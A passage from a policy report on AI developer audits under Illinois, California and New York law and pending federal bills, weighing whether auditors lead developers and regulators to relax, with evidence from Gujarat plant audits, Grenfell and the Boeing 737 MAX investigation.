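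The lawyer Jonathan Tam notes that none of these proposals was law by the end of November. California's law on safety frameworks and incident reports has applied since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. The new Congress may change the federal bills considerably. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws and to add audits of recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to her changes.

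### Whether auditors make others do less

A developer might check its own work less carefully if it expects an auditor to find the mistakes, as Rydon expected building control to do at Grenfell. Illinois law doesn't excuse this, because the audit doesn't replace the developer's other duties. Auditing internal controls also gives a developer a reason to keep better records, since it can hardly show that it ran a test if nobody wrote down the result.

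The plants in Gujarat polluted less when their auditors became more honest, so stricter auditing made those companies do more. But plants in both groups already had auditors, so the experiment can't show whether companies relax when they get an auditor for the first time. A company might well relax if its auditor is lenient, because it gets a reassuring report without having to change anything.

Regulators may relax too. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, a US House committee investigated how the Federal Aviation Administration had approved the model. Its final report in 2020 criticised the agency for leaving too much of the work to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf, some of whom had not passed on important information. The case is weaker evidence about independent auditors because those employees worked for the manufacturer, but it shows that an agency can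 hand over so much checking that it no longer knows what to ask.

The Illinois act requires state officials to review developers' reports of critical safety incidents, but not the audits. An official with little time could treat the existence of an audit as a sign that all is well, much as the Grenfell surveyor was reassured by the professionals' silence. Officials will at least hear from large developers between audits, because these developers must send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, by default every three months.

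A regulator could instead use audits to decide where to look. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2018) reports another experiment in Gujarat, in which the regulator inspected some plants twice as often. Compliance rose only slightly. The extra inspections went to randomly chosen plants and found fewer extreme violators than inspections of plants that officials had picked. More inspections therefore achieved little without some idea of where the worst problems were.

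California's list of limitations could show officials what an auditor did not check at an AI company, if the law required auditors to send them the list. For example, an auditor might report that it had read the company's rules for isolating tests but had not seen the network records. An official would then know which records to request and which engineer to call, and wouldn't need to repeat the rest of the audit.
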